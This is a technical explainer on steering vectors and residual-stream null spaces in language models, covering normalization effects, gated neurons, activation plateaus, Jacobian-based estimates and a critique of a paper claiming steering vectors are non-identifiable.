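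*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence closer to concept vectors. They studied directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, and selected those that overlap most with the ten weakest singular directions of the unembedding. Removing the information along some of these directions changed the entropy much more than removing it along random ones. In the strongest case, freezing the RMSNorm scale made the change substantially smaller. Other directions in the group had a negligible effect on entropy, so overlap with the effective null space doesn't by itself show that a direction acts through the scale.

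### Why the same vector matters less where the state is long

Normalization also makes an edit's effect depend on the state's length. States tend to grow as layers add to them, and Gupta and colleagues found that state length varies widely, with extreme growth in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A steering vector of fixed length may therefore have a weaker effect in a late layer than in an early one, even if the same kinds of readers respond to it.

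The length can also vary greatly between positions in the same layer. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the length of the state at the first token, a common attention sink, grows in layer 3 from about 500 to about 3,600, which is close to ten times the length at other positions.

Suppose we add a vector of length 100 at right angles to the state.

| | State of length 500 | State of length 3,600 |
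|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector relative to the state | 20% | 2.8% |
| Reduction of everything else through the scale | 1.9% | 0.04% |

A reader that responds to the vector receives about 7 times less of it at the longer state, because normalization divides it by a larger number. The vector's effect through the normalization scale is about 50 times smaller, because it depends on the square of the vector's length relative to the state. If adding the same vector at every position has no effect at the first token, the test has therefore used a much smaller relative step there. Scaling the vector in proportion to each state's length makes the positions comparable.

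### The frozen-scale check

The check compares three runs on the same input:

1. Run the model without the edit and record the denominator of every normalization at every token position.
2. Add the vector and let the model run normally. The change in the output is the total effect.
3. Add the vector again, but divide by the recorded denominators. The change in the output is the direct effect.

With LayerNorm, only the denominator needs freezing. Subtracting the mean is a linear step, so the third run can perform it as usual. If the edit comes right before the unembedding, only one denominator needs freezing. If it comes earlier, freezing all later denominators shows how much of the effect remains without any change of scale, and freezing only one shows how much of the effect passes through that normalization.

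| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | The reader's output doesn't depend on the vector at these inputs and step sizes |
| Near zero | Clear | The vector acts through the scale |
| Clear | Similar | The reader responds to the vector itself |
| Clear | Near zero | The response to the vector and the change of scale cancel |

Reporting both effects is better than reporting only the share that the scale explains, because that share can be meaningless. For example, if the direct effect is −0.3 and the change of scale adds 0.2, the total is −0.1, and the formula 1 − direct/total gives a share of −2.

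Because of what Xu found, the comparison should use the probabilities or the loss, not the size of the change in the logits.

Keeping the state's length constant doesn't replace freezing the scale. If we add 12c to 4a + 3b and then shrink the result back to length 5, the coefficient of a falls from 4 to 20/13. Normalization then divides it by 5, giving 4/13, the same output as if we hadn't shrunk the state. Steering methods that rotate the state without changing its length therefore don't avoid the effect.

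The frozen run can produce states that a real run never does. In the example, the normalized state would be 13/5 = 2.6 times as long as usual. This doesn't matter if the reader is a single matrix, but an MLP may respond to such an input in ways it never would in practice. The direct effect of a large edit is therefore less reliable when the reader includes further layers. The total effect is what the edit does to the actual model, and the frozen run only helps explain it.

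If the check suggests that a vector acts through the scale, comparing it with a second vector can confirm this. The reader's matrix must also map the second vector to zero, and the two vectors must have the same length and the same dot product with the state. For example, adding 12 times a fourth perpendicular vector to 4a + 3b also gives a state of length 13 and an output of 4/13. If both vectors have the same total effect on the reader, then the reader responds to the first vector's length but ignores the concept it represents.

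## Checking how the effect changes with the input and the step size

Freezing the normalization scale leaves the network's other nonlinear operations in place. Any of them can make a vector affect a reader's output on one input but not on another, or only when the step is large enough. A ReLU unit's output stays at zero under any change that keeps its input below the threshold, as in the earlier example ReLU(u·h − 1). In gated MLPs and attention, it is harder to tell from the weights which changes have no effect.

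### Gates and saturated attention

Each neuron in Llama's MLP takes two dot products with the normalized state h and adds the following to the stream:

SiLU(g·h) × (u·h) × w

Here g and u are the neuron's rows in the gate and up matrices, and w is the vector that the neuron writes. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is 0 at z = 0, close to z for large positive z, and close to 0 for large negative z. The neuron's output therefore changes with u·h only if the gate, SiLU(g·h), is not zero.

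Suppose that adding a vector a raises g·h by 2 without changing u·h, and adding a vector b raises u·h by 1 without changing g·h. The table shows the number that multiplies w.

| g·h | u·h | No edit | Add a | Add b | Add both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 | 3.93 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.76 | 0 | 3.52 |
| −6 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 |

At the state in the first row, adding any multiple of a alone or b alone leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, but adding a + b changes it. The neuron's Jacobian there is zero, so the local null space contains every direction. Adding a tenth of the vector a + b changes the activation by 0.011, and adding the full vector changes it by 1.76, so a step ten times as long has an effect 160 times as large.

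Stacking the gate and up matrices, as in the weight calculation, can still show that a vector is unused. If both matrices map the vector to zero, adding it doesn't affect the neuron at any state, except through any change of scale. If only one of them does, whether the vector affects the neuron depends on the state.

Gates can also determine the sign of what a neuron writes. Shone and Dunlap found that the layer-28 neuron that adds "John" in unrelated contexts has an open gate only when its activation is negative. It therefore adds −w, so interpreting w itself would give the wrong sign.

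Softmax creates a similar condition in attention. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, and adding a vector at the second token raises that token's score.

| Increase in the second score | Second token's weight, initial scores 12, 2, 1 | Second token's weight, initial scores 2, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99% |
| 10 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 99% | over 99.9% |

In the middle column, the attention is saturated on the first token, and an increase of 5 has little effect. In the last column, the same increase more than doubles the second token's weight. Saturation also reduces the effect of changing the second token's value. Raising that value by 100 raises the head's output by 42 in the unsaturated case but by only 0.005 in the saturated one.

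### A vector that switches on a silent unit

Grant and colleagues built a small ReLU circuit to show that steering can succeed by a route that the network never uses on natural inputs. The state has four coordinates and feeds three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

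| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state + δ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state + δ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding δ moves both B states to class A, so it succeeds completely if we check only the class. The first state changes class only because unit 3 switches on, and unit 3 is inactive at all four natural states. The second changes class through unit 1, which is also active at a natural A state.

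A researcher who recorded only natural activity might leave out unit 3 and treat any vector that doesn't affect units 1 and 2 as unused. The vector (0, 0, −1, 0) would then count as unused, since neither unit depends on h₃. Adding it once to the first B state leaves the score at 0, but adding it twice activates unit 3 and raises the score to 1.

Varying the length of δ shows how much the two B states differ:

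| Added to the state | Score, first B state | Score, second B state |
|---|---|---|
| −δ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5δ | 0 | 0.125 |
| δ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5δ | 1.5 | 0.875 |

The first state responds only when the step exceeds two-thirds of δ, while the second responds to any positive step. Neither responds to a step of any size in the −δ direction. Testing only 0.5δ on the first state would have classified the vector as part of the behavioral null space.

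Grant and colleagues checked the flip by projecting the edited state onto the set of weighted averages of natural A states, here the line segment between the two. Unit 3 then switches off and the score returns to 0, which they take to confirm that the flip depended on leaving the natural range. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both edited states project onto the segment's midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the circuit gives that point a score of 0 even though it is the average of class A. The second flip therefore also fails the check, although it uses a natural route. Looking at which units switched on is more informative here than the projection.

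Switching on a silent unit can also cause a dormant change, which affects the class only in some contexts. The paper adds a class C to the circuit, whose score is the sum of unit 3's output and a number supplied by the context. A natural B state moves to class C once that number exceeds 1.25, but after δ has switched on unit 3 at the first B state, 0.75 is enough.

### Activation plateaus

Large models also have thresholds that don't come from any single unit. These are the boundaries of the stable regions mentioned earlier, also called activation plateaus. A step that stays within a plateau hardly changes the output.

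In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel measured how far a state in GPT-2 small can move before the model's output changes. They took 10-token pieces of web text, edited the last token's state after the first layer, and compared the next-token probabilities with those of the unedited run. When they rotated a state in a random direction without changing its length, the probabilities hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a step of 68% of the state's length. When they started from a random point instead of a state produced by text, the probabilities changed immediately. A behavioral null space measured at artificial states can therefore differ greatly from one measured at natural states.

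The position of the readout also matters. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, ran GPT-2 Large on pairs of texts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They gradually moved the last token's state from its value in the first text to its value in the second and recorded the outputs. The output changed at a fairly even rate for some pairs, but for others it stayed close to the first text's output, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's.

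Each additional layer between the edit and the readout made the plateaus flatter and the boundary sharper. A step can therefore have almost no effect on the final output even though the next few layers respond to it.

To find what causes the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim held either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at their average over the whole path. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus. Shinkle later commented that attention had been a plausible cause because softmax can give a plateau-like response when one score changes. A version of the model without LayerNorm produced almost the same curves, so plateaus can form without a changing scale.

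They also calculated the MLPs' Jacobians along the path. These were larger near the boundary, where many neurons crossed zero at about the same point. The layers' Jacobians roughly multiply, so a modest peak in each layer can become a steep boundary after many layers. A Jacobian taken at the unedited state describes only the flat part, so it doesn't show that there is a boundary further along the path.

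*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* finds no stable regions in untrained models, so the architecture alone doesn't produce them. It also finds that their boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models. It is less clear why the regions form. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider error correction and general robustness as explanations. They also consider that natural states may lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and that later layers return states to it after small deviations.

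### Why one step size doesn't suit every input

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped the boundaries in larger models in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved states of constant length around circles and measured how fast the resulting state changed a few layers later. On a circle through two natural states, it changed slowly near each state, with a barrier of fast change in between. They found no such barrier between two artificial states with the same average and covariance (a measure of how the coordinates vary together) as natural ones. The height of the barrier distinguished natural from artificial pairs almost perfectly in the three models they tested.

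They argue that steering works by moving a state across a barrier. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the state of the first response token into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. They used a stronger push for this than is usual when steering is applied at every position.

If steering has to cross a barrier, the right length should depend on where the state starts. The researchers tested this with a difference-of-means vector from layer 16 that moves Llama 3.1 from English toward Chinese. For each state, their adaptive method finds the slow region on the far side of the barrier and chooses the length that lands there. They compared this method with a single fixed length and with the best length for each state, chosen in hindsight, on 10,000 English tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text. The table shows how often the model's most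 probable next token was Chinese and how often it was clearly not Chinese. The rest were neutral, such as punctuation.

| Length of the vector | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other text | Not Chinese, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59% | 17% | 59% | 19% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68% | 11% | 75% | 8% |
| Adaptive | 69% | 11% | 78% | 7% |
| Best in hindsight | 79% | 4% | 82% | 4% |

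The adaptive method improves only slightly on a well-tuned fixed length, so the evidence that barriers explain steering is suggestive at most. The bottom row matters more for null-space claims. On Wikipedia, choosing the length separately for each state raises the share of Chinese tokens from 68% to 79%. So on roughly one state in ten, a researcher using the tuned length would miss a switch to Chinese that another length of the same vector produces. On some other states, mostly in the middle of a word, every length produced English.

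### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors with one effect

A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with a 2,048-dimensional stream, shows that many directions can be inactive at one length and active at another. The researcher began with a vector of length 7 that, when added at layer 8, made the model answer in Python code. An algorithm had found this vector by searching for the one that most changed the state at layer 16.

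Gradient descent then searched for a second vector that was perpendicular to the first but produced nearly the same layer-16 state on one prompt. The search continued, with each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones. Roughly the first 800 had much the same effect as the original, including on other prompts, but most of those found after about the first 1,000 no longer produced code.

The new vectors had a length of about 20, longer than the original. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, the model gave its usual answer. A test at length 7 that measured only whether the model wrote code would have counted these directions as unused.

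One explanation is that the model represents a common concept such as code redundantly, in many separate directions. Another is that the vectors are adversarial, meaning the search found unnatural states that happen to trigger the behavior. The vectors are long, which supports the second explanation, but the search didn't penalize length, so shorter vectors might also exist. The vectors also work on prompts other than the one used in the search, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

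A third proposal is that all the vectors share a small component along a single coding direction d. The squared cosines between d and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so for 800 such vectors the typical cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A typical vector of length 20 then has a component of at most about 0.7 along d. Shortening the vector to length 7 reduces that component to at most about 0.25, which could fall below a threshold.

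The averages of the vectors make this proposal less convincing. Averaging 20 vectors preserves the component they share, so the average should still make the model write code, but it didn't. The other components mostly cancel, and the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of only 20/√20, or about 4.5. When the researcher scaled the average back up, as a commenter had suggested, the effect returned. The shared direction can explain why the rescaled average works but not why the short one fails, unless something besides the component along d also matters.

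Another commenter tested the vectors on a new prompt, "How do I feed the cat?", and found that different coding vectors at layer 8 led to nearly parallel states at layer 16. Random vectors did not, and the last vectors in the series did so less than the early ones. Layers 9 to 16 therefore map many different edits to almost the same result. This is partly because the search rewarded matching layer-16 states, but the match wasn't specific to the prompt used in the search. This finding describes how the vectors come to have the same effect, but doesn't explain why so many of them exist.

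Let v₁ and v₂ be two of the new coding vectors. Their difference has length 20√2, or about 28. If v₂ is already in the state, adding v₁ − v₂ replaces it with v₁, and the model still writes code. By that output measure, this very long step is in the null space of layers 9 onward at the steered state, although those layers respond to a step of 20 along v₁ at the original state.

### One direction with several effects

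So far, a longer step has either done nothing or strengthened an effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that one direction can have entirely different effects at different lengths. He trained a single vector to steer a language model toward four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. Each task has its own length, at which the vector steers toward that task alone.

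In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task, but whose sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. The two results contradict a common form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a longer vector means more of a concept and the sum of two vectors means both concepts at once.

The gated neuron already had the second property on a small scale, because a and b did nothing separately but had an effect together. Three ReLU units are enough for the first property. If t is the length of the step, the combination

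ReLU(t − 1) − 2 ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(t − 3)

is 0 up to t = 1, rises to 1 at t = 2, and is 0 again from t = 3 onward. A test at t = 0.5 and t = 4 would find nothing. The trained vectors may well work differently, but the example shows that a response confined to a range of lengths requires nothing exotic.

Someone who measured only negative sentiment would see no effect at three of Hewitt's four lengths. A null result at one length is therefore no evidence about a shorter length. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) make a related theoretical prediction that some effects of steering don't grow steadily with its strength. They tested their predictions on eleven language models.

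Hewitt sees no reason to call a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder's direction more natural than a vector trained to have four effects. He is answering the objection that such a vector is unnatural and tells us little about the directions a model uses. Averages of high-dimensional states are odd objects too, he argues, and trained vectors steer better and damage the text less. He invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes his examples, but accepts that such a definition may exist and that his results don't rule out that the model treats some directions linearly.

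How much the objection matters depends on the claim. A single counterexample refutes the claim that no step along a direction changes the output, however the researcher found the vector. The objection matters more when the claim is that a model doesn't use a direction on ordinary text, because ordinary states may never lie that far along it. Researchers can test part of the dispute by measuring how far ordinary states lie along the direction.

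### The step-size sweep

A sweep adds the same vector at many lengths to many natural states. It takes six steps:

1. Collect the states that the claim covers, such as the last-token states of 1,000 passages, and record the unedited outputs.
2. Calculate the dot product of each state with v/‖v‖, the vector scaled to length 1, and record how widely the results spread. This is the natural variation along v.
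3. Add v and −v at lengths from well below this spread to well above it, and record the change in the output for every passage.
4. Where the output changes a lot between two neighboring lengths, add lengths in between.
5. For each passage, note the shortest step that exceeds the tolerance.
6. Repeat the sweep with comparison vectors of the same lengths.

The shortest step in item 5 is a simple measure of a plateau's size. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) used a similar measure in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. For each of 1,000 edits, they recorded the step at which the distance between the edited and unedited states at layer 11 exceeded 20.

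The result can depend on the choice of comparison vectors. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 small is much less sensitive to random vectors drawn equally from all directions than to random vectors with the covariance of real states, so almost any concept vector would look important compared with the former. They also reported that moving toward another real state had an earlier effect than moving toward a random point. Heimersheim later became less confident in this because the researchers made the random directions by subtracting the starting state from a random point, so those directions contained the starting state. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) proposes a baseline of random directions that doesn't use the starting state. Compared with this baseline, directions from sparse autoencoders had larger or smaller effects depending on the type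 of autoencoder.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use an easily reproduced comparison vector, the average of the differences between 30 randomly chosen pairs of natural states. It is built the same way as a difference-of-means vector but does not represent a concept.

The next table shows invented results for 1,000 passages and a tolerance of 0.01 in KL divergence. Suppose that 95% of the natural states differ from the average along v by at most 15% of the state's length.

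| Step, relative to the state's length | Passages over tolerance, v | Passages over tolerance, −v | Passages over tolerance, comparison vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 20% | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| 50% | 410 | 530 | 700 |

At 5%, the comparison vector has no effect either, so the zeros aren't evidence of anything specific to v. At 20%, v changes the output on far fewer passages than the comparison vector does, but −v changes it on 12. The model's states normally vary by 15%, which falls between the second and third rows, so this sweep can't yet support the claim that the model ignores v over that normal range. It needs steps between 10% and 20%.

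The median would hide most of this, because it stays within the tolerance for v even at 50%, where 410 passages exceed the tolerance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report medians over 30 short prompts, which suits their comparison of directions but wouldn't support a claim about every input. If a vector affects 1% of inputs, 30 randomly chosen prompts will include none of the affected inputs 74% of the time. Finding no effect on 1,000 random passages is better evidence, because it rules out, with 95% confidence, that the vector affects more than about 0.3% of similar text.

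For rarer effects, it is more efficient to look for inputs that are likely to produce a response. One can use the weights to find neurons whose up rows have a large dot product with v, then run the model on varied text to see where their gates open. One can also look for prompts on which the heads whose value matrices respond to v attend strongly to the edited token. If the output stays within tolerance on these inputs, the null result no longer depends on those gates being closed or on those heads attending to other tokens.

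## Estimating what all later layers ignore, with a published claim worked through

A step-size sweep tests one vector at a time, and a stream with 4,096 dimensions has far too many directions to sweep. Derivatives narrow the search by showing which directions the rest of the network responds to at each input, though only for very small steps. One can then sweep the few directions that look unused.

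### Measuring the response at one input

We treat all the layers after the edit as one reader ψ that outputs the next-token logits. For input i, let h_i be the state at the edited position and J_i the Jacobian of ψ at that state. The response to a small step along v is then the Jacobian-vector product J_i v.

In Llama-3.1-8B, J_i has 128,256 × 4,096 entries, or about 525 million, but one can get J_i v without calculating them all. Software for automatic differentiation returns the product directly. Two ordinary runs of the model give nearly the same result for a small ε:

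J_i v ≈ [ψ(h_i + εv) − ψ(h_i − εv)] / 2ε

Language models often run on 16-bit numbers, which are too coarse for this subtraction, so 32-bit numbers are safer.

### Combining many inputs

If J_i v = 0, then v is in the local null space at input i, but it may be outside the local null space at every other input. To cover N inputs together, we average the products JᵀJ:

M = E[JᵀJ] = (J₁ᵀJ₁ + … + J_NᵀJ_N) / N

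For any vector v, vᵀMv is the average of ‖J_i v‖² over the inputs. None of these squares can be negative, so the average is zero only if v is in the local null space at every input. The null space of M is therefore the intersection of all N local null spaces. Stacking the N Jacobians into one tall matrix, as we did with the matrices of several heads, would give the same null space.

An eigenvector of M is a direction a with Ma = λa. If a has length 1, the eigenvalue λ is the average squared response per unit step along a. A near-zero eigenvalue means that small steps along a have little effect on average across the sampled inputs, but the squared response at any one input can be as large as Nλ. The largest response is therefore worth checking separately unless λ is far below 1/N.

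The length of the change in the logits is also a poor output measure, because it counts shifts that softmax cancels. KL divergence avoids this and is easier to estimate. Draw a token y at random from the model's own prediction, and let g be the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the state. For a small step tv,

average KL divergence ≈ (t²/2) × average of (g·v)²

Computing each g takes one backward pass, and the average of ggᵀ replaces M. To include later tokens, one can sample a whole continuation and use the gradient of its log-probability.

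The full procedure is:

1. Fix the layer, the token positions, the set of inputs and the output measure.
2. Calculate a gradient g at each input, with several draws of y if possible.
3. If the claim states the step relative to the state's length, multiply each g by that length.
4. Average ggᵀ and find the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
5. Recalculate the average and the largest (g·v)² for these eigenvectors on new inputs.
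6. Sweep the step size for those that still look unused.

Step 5 matters because a small sample makes some directions look null when they aren't, an error that can be caught with new inputs. With K gradients, the averaged matrix has rank K at most. In Llama, 1,000 gradients would leave at least 3,096 directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero, even if the model responded equally to all 4,096. Using four times as many gradients as dimensions removes the exact zeros, but the smallest eigenvalues are still underestimated. If the true eigenvalues were all equal, the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts that the smallest estimate would be only about a quarter of the true value.

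For one particular vector, such as the part of a concept vector that a head ignores, it is enough to calculate g·v at each input, without the matrix.

### Why the average Jacobian misleads

The null space of the average Jacobian, E[J], can include directions that later layers use, because effects of opposite sign cancel in the average. If a step along v changes an output by +1 on half of the inputs and by −1 on the other half, the average effect is 0, but the average squared effect is 1.

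Llama's gated neurons can produce such a pair of effects. SiLU has a slope of 0.5 at zero, so when g·h is 0, raising g·h slightly changes the activation at a rate of +1 per unit if u·h is 2, and −1 per unit if u·h is −2.

Cancellation can also create a null direction from two readers that share none. Suppose the Jacobian is [1 0] at one input and [0 1] at another.

| Vector | Response at input 1 | Response at input 2 | Average | Average square |
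|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The average Jacobian is [0.5 0.5], and its null space contains (1, −1), although the reader responds to this vector at both inputs. E[JᵀJ] is half the identity matrix, so its null space contains only the zero vector. This is correct because the two inputs' local null spaces are lines that meet only at the origin.

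The two averages are related by

E‖Jv‖² = ‖E[J]v‖² + E‖(J − E[J])v‖²

The first term on the right is the part of the response that stays the same across inputs, and the second is the part that varies. If E[J]v is clearly nonzero, later layers must respond to v on some inputs, but if it is zero, the second term can still have any size. An averaged Jacobian can therefore provide evidence that later layers read a direction, but not that they ignore it.

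*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) splits the length of E[J]v into three factors. One is the average size of the response to v. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the responses agree across later token positions and across contexts. So a direction can have large effects that nearly cancel out when averaged over positions and contexts.

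They tested this on small transformers trained to predict artificial sequences. In one experiment, the sequences depended on three binary hidden states, and a key determined whether a token showed a state correctly or flipped. One state was flipped half of the time, one an eighth of the time and one never. An ideal predictor's responses to the half-flipped state cancel to zero on average, even though it uses that state whenever it appears. In the averaged Jacobians of the trained transformers, the three states ranked in the predicted order, with the half-flipped one last. The cancellation was only partial, because the transformers responded to that state more consistently than the ideal predictor did.

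### Where averaged Jacobians are useful

Cancellation helps when looking for effects that hold in most contexts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens for this purpose in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they average the Jacobian from that layer's state to the final state over 1,000 prompts, all starting positions and all later positions. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix gives one vector per vocabulary token. They average because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use of the concept in that prompt.

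These vectors also work for steering. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports tests on 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's vector halfway through the network made that word the top candidate for at least 92% of the words tested. The averaged Jacobian also predicted how the probabilities of the other words would shift, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when the words were shuffled. So a first-order average can help predict the effects of a fairly large edit, at least for directions selected for their consistent effects, but it gives no information about directions whose effects cancel.

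*Shaped SAEs* (2026) comes closer to a null-space claim. It divides the singular directions of an averaged Jacobian into a "live" group, which has the largest singular values, and a quiet group containing the rest. It then projects states onto the live group before training a sparse autoencoder. The paper cautions that quiet directions may still carry semantic information. They may also have large effects that differ in sign from one context to another.

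Ostrow and colleagues calculated 768 Jacobians for each of four models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on texts that ranged from news and poems to contracts and code. When they plotted the singular values and singular directions, the average Jacobian clearly differed from the individual ones. It is therefore risky to treat the null space of the average as typical, although the plots don't show how many used directions averaging hides.

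### Directions that don't vary and directions that nothing reads

Instead of using the Jacobian, researchers sometimes record the residual stream on many prompts, calculate its covariance matrix, and call the directions with almost no variance a null space. But low variance doesn't show that later layers ignore a direction, because they could still respond to a change along it.

| | Later layers respond | Later layers don't respond |
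|---|---|---|
| Natural states vary along the direction | Used on ordinary inputs | Disconnected direction |
| Natural states don't vary along it | Dormant direction | Neither varied nor read |

A covariance matrix shows which row a direction belongs to, and a Jacobian helps determine the column. Steering moves states to places they wouldn't reach by themselves, so one needs to know the column for directions in the bottom row.

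Ostrow and colleagues prove that an averaged Jacobian doesn't determine how much the states vary along the directions it selects. In their example, only one of two perpendicular directions survives the averaging. If the states have a variance of 0.01 along the surviving direction and 1 along the other, the surviving direction accounts for about 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises this to 99% without changing any Jacobian. Similarly, in real models, the directions that the Jacobian lens finds have broad effects on the output, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of the state these directions describe never accounts for more than 10% of its variance.

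Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, instead calculated the exact Jacobian of every layer in three models on 1,000 text samples, then multiplied the Jacobians to track a small change through to the end of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank fell from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for all the layers together. Training accounts for much of this concentration. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank for all the layers together was about 326 before training and about 42 afterwards.

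Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end. Their number is an entropy-based rank calculated from squared singular values, so it measures how concentrated the response is, not how many directions produce no response. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 would score about 20, although it responds to 100 directions. The result does suggest that a small step in a random direction has much less effect than a step of the same size along the few strongest directions.

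### The case that steering vectors are not unique

In February 2026, Venkatesh and Kurapath made a much-needed attempt to state formally what successful steering proves, in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They list another version, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, as accepted at an ICLR 2026 workshop on representational alignment.

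They call two steering vectors v and v′ equivalent if adding αv or αv′ produces the same output on every prompt and at every strength α. Their theorem states that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions. The main argument is that adding any multiple of a vector from the Jacobian's null space to v leaves v's first-order effect unchanged. If this is right, a steering experiment can't show that v is the unique direction for a concept, because infinitely many other directions would have given the same result.

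The experiments use the middle layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and cover five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath calculated a difference-of-means vector v and added a random vector v⊥ at right angles to it. They compared the trait scores of texts steered with v and with v + v⊥ using Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the scores' typical spread. Most of the mean d values were below 0.2, the conventional mark for a small effect. Two normal distributions that differ by d = 0.2 overlap by 92%.

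The similarity also held up reasonably well when the prompts changed topic or genre. The steering vectors reliably shifted the traits, so they weren't equivalent merely because they had no effect. Hundreds of perpendicular vectors made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code, which is independent evidence for the same conclusion.

It is therefore quite plausible that a successful steering vector has many substitutes. The paper also attributes these substitutes to a large null space, which it estimates at 86% to 94% of the residual stream and calls semantically inert, but that explanation needs separate evidence.

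### From one prompt to every prompt

The definition of equivalence covers all prompts, but the proof uses the Jacobian at one prompt. A vector in the null space at that prompt may not be in the null space at another. With the Jacobians [1 0] and [0 1] from the table above, any vector v has infinitely many equivalents at each prompt, but only v itself is equivalent to v at both.

The proof also requires the Jacobian's rank to be below d, but the theorem's stated assumptions require only a rank of at least 1. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the matrix's shape allows a rank of d, and at that rank the exact null space contains only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the rank is much lower in practice. A low effective rank would support approximate equivalence, but the theorem would then need to specify a threshold and a step size.

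For several prompts, the appendix correctly notes that the shared null space is the intersection of the separate ones. It then assumes that all prompts probe the same directions, so that adding prompts doesn't shrink the shared null space. The paper doesn't measure whether this is true, and a simple calculation that isn't in the paper shows how much the result depends on it. Suppose each prompt's Jacobian in Llama has rank 57, the effective rank that the paper uses. If all prompts share one reading space, the null space keeps 4,039 dimensions regardless of the number of prompts. If their reading spaces are independent, 72 prompts are enough to eliminate the null space. For Qwen, with a rank of 139 in 2,048 dimensions, 15 are enough. Real models probably lie somewhere in between, and computing E[JᵀJ] would show where.

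Another argument in the paper is that a different steering vector gives the same behavior if the state's coordinates are changed and the next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate. This is true, but steering a model with fixed weights cannot make that change, as stated in the appendix.

### What the 86% to 94% refers to

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from activations rather than Jacobians. They recorded states on 200 prompts, calculated their covariance matrix, counted the singular values above 0.01, and treated the remaining dimensions as the null space. This method finds directions along which the states hardly vary, but the later layers may respond strongly to any of them.

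The sample size also limits how many dimensions the method can identify as non-null. If each prompt contributes one state, the covariance matrix of the 200 states has rank at most 199. At least 95% of Llama's dimensions and 90% of Qwen's would then count as null, even if natural states varied in every direction.

The reported fractions don't match the paper's formula, (d − rank)/d. The last column below applies the formula to the reported ranks.

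| Model | Depth | Effective rank | Fraction in the paper | Fraction by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, d = 4,096 | 1/4 | 57 | 0.943 | 0.986 |
| Llama | 1/2 | 59 | 0.941 | 0.986 |
| Llama | 3/4 | 63 | 0.937 | 0.985 |
| Qwen, d = 2,048 | 1/4 | 139 | 0.861 | 0.932 |
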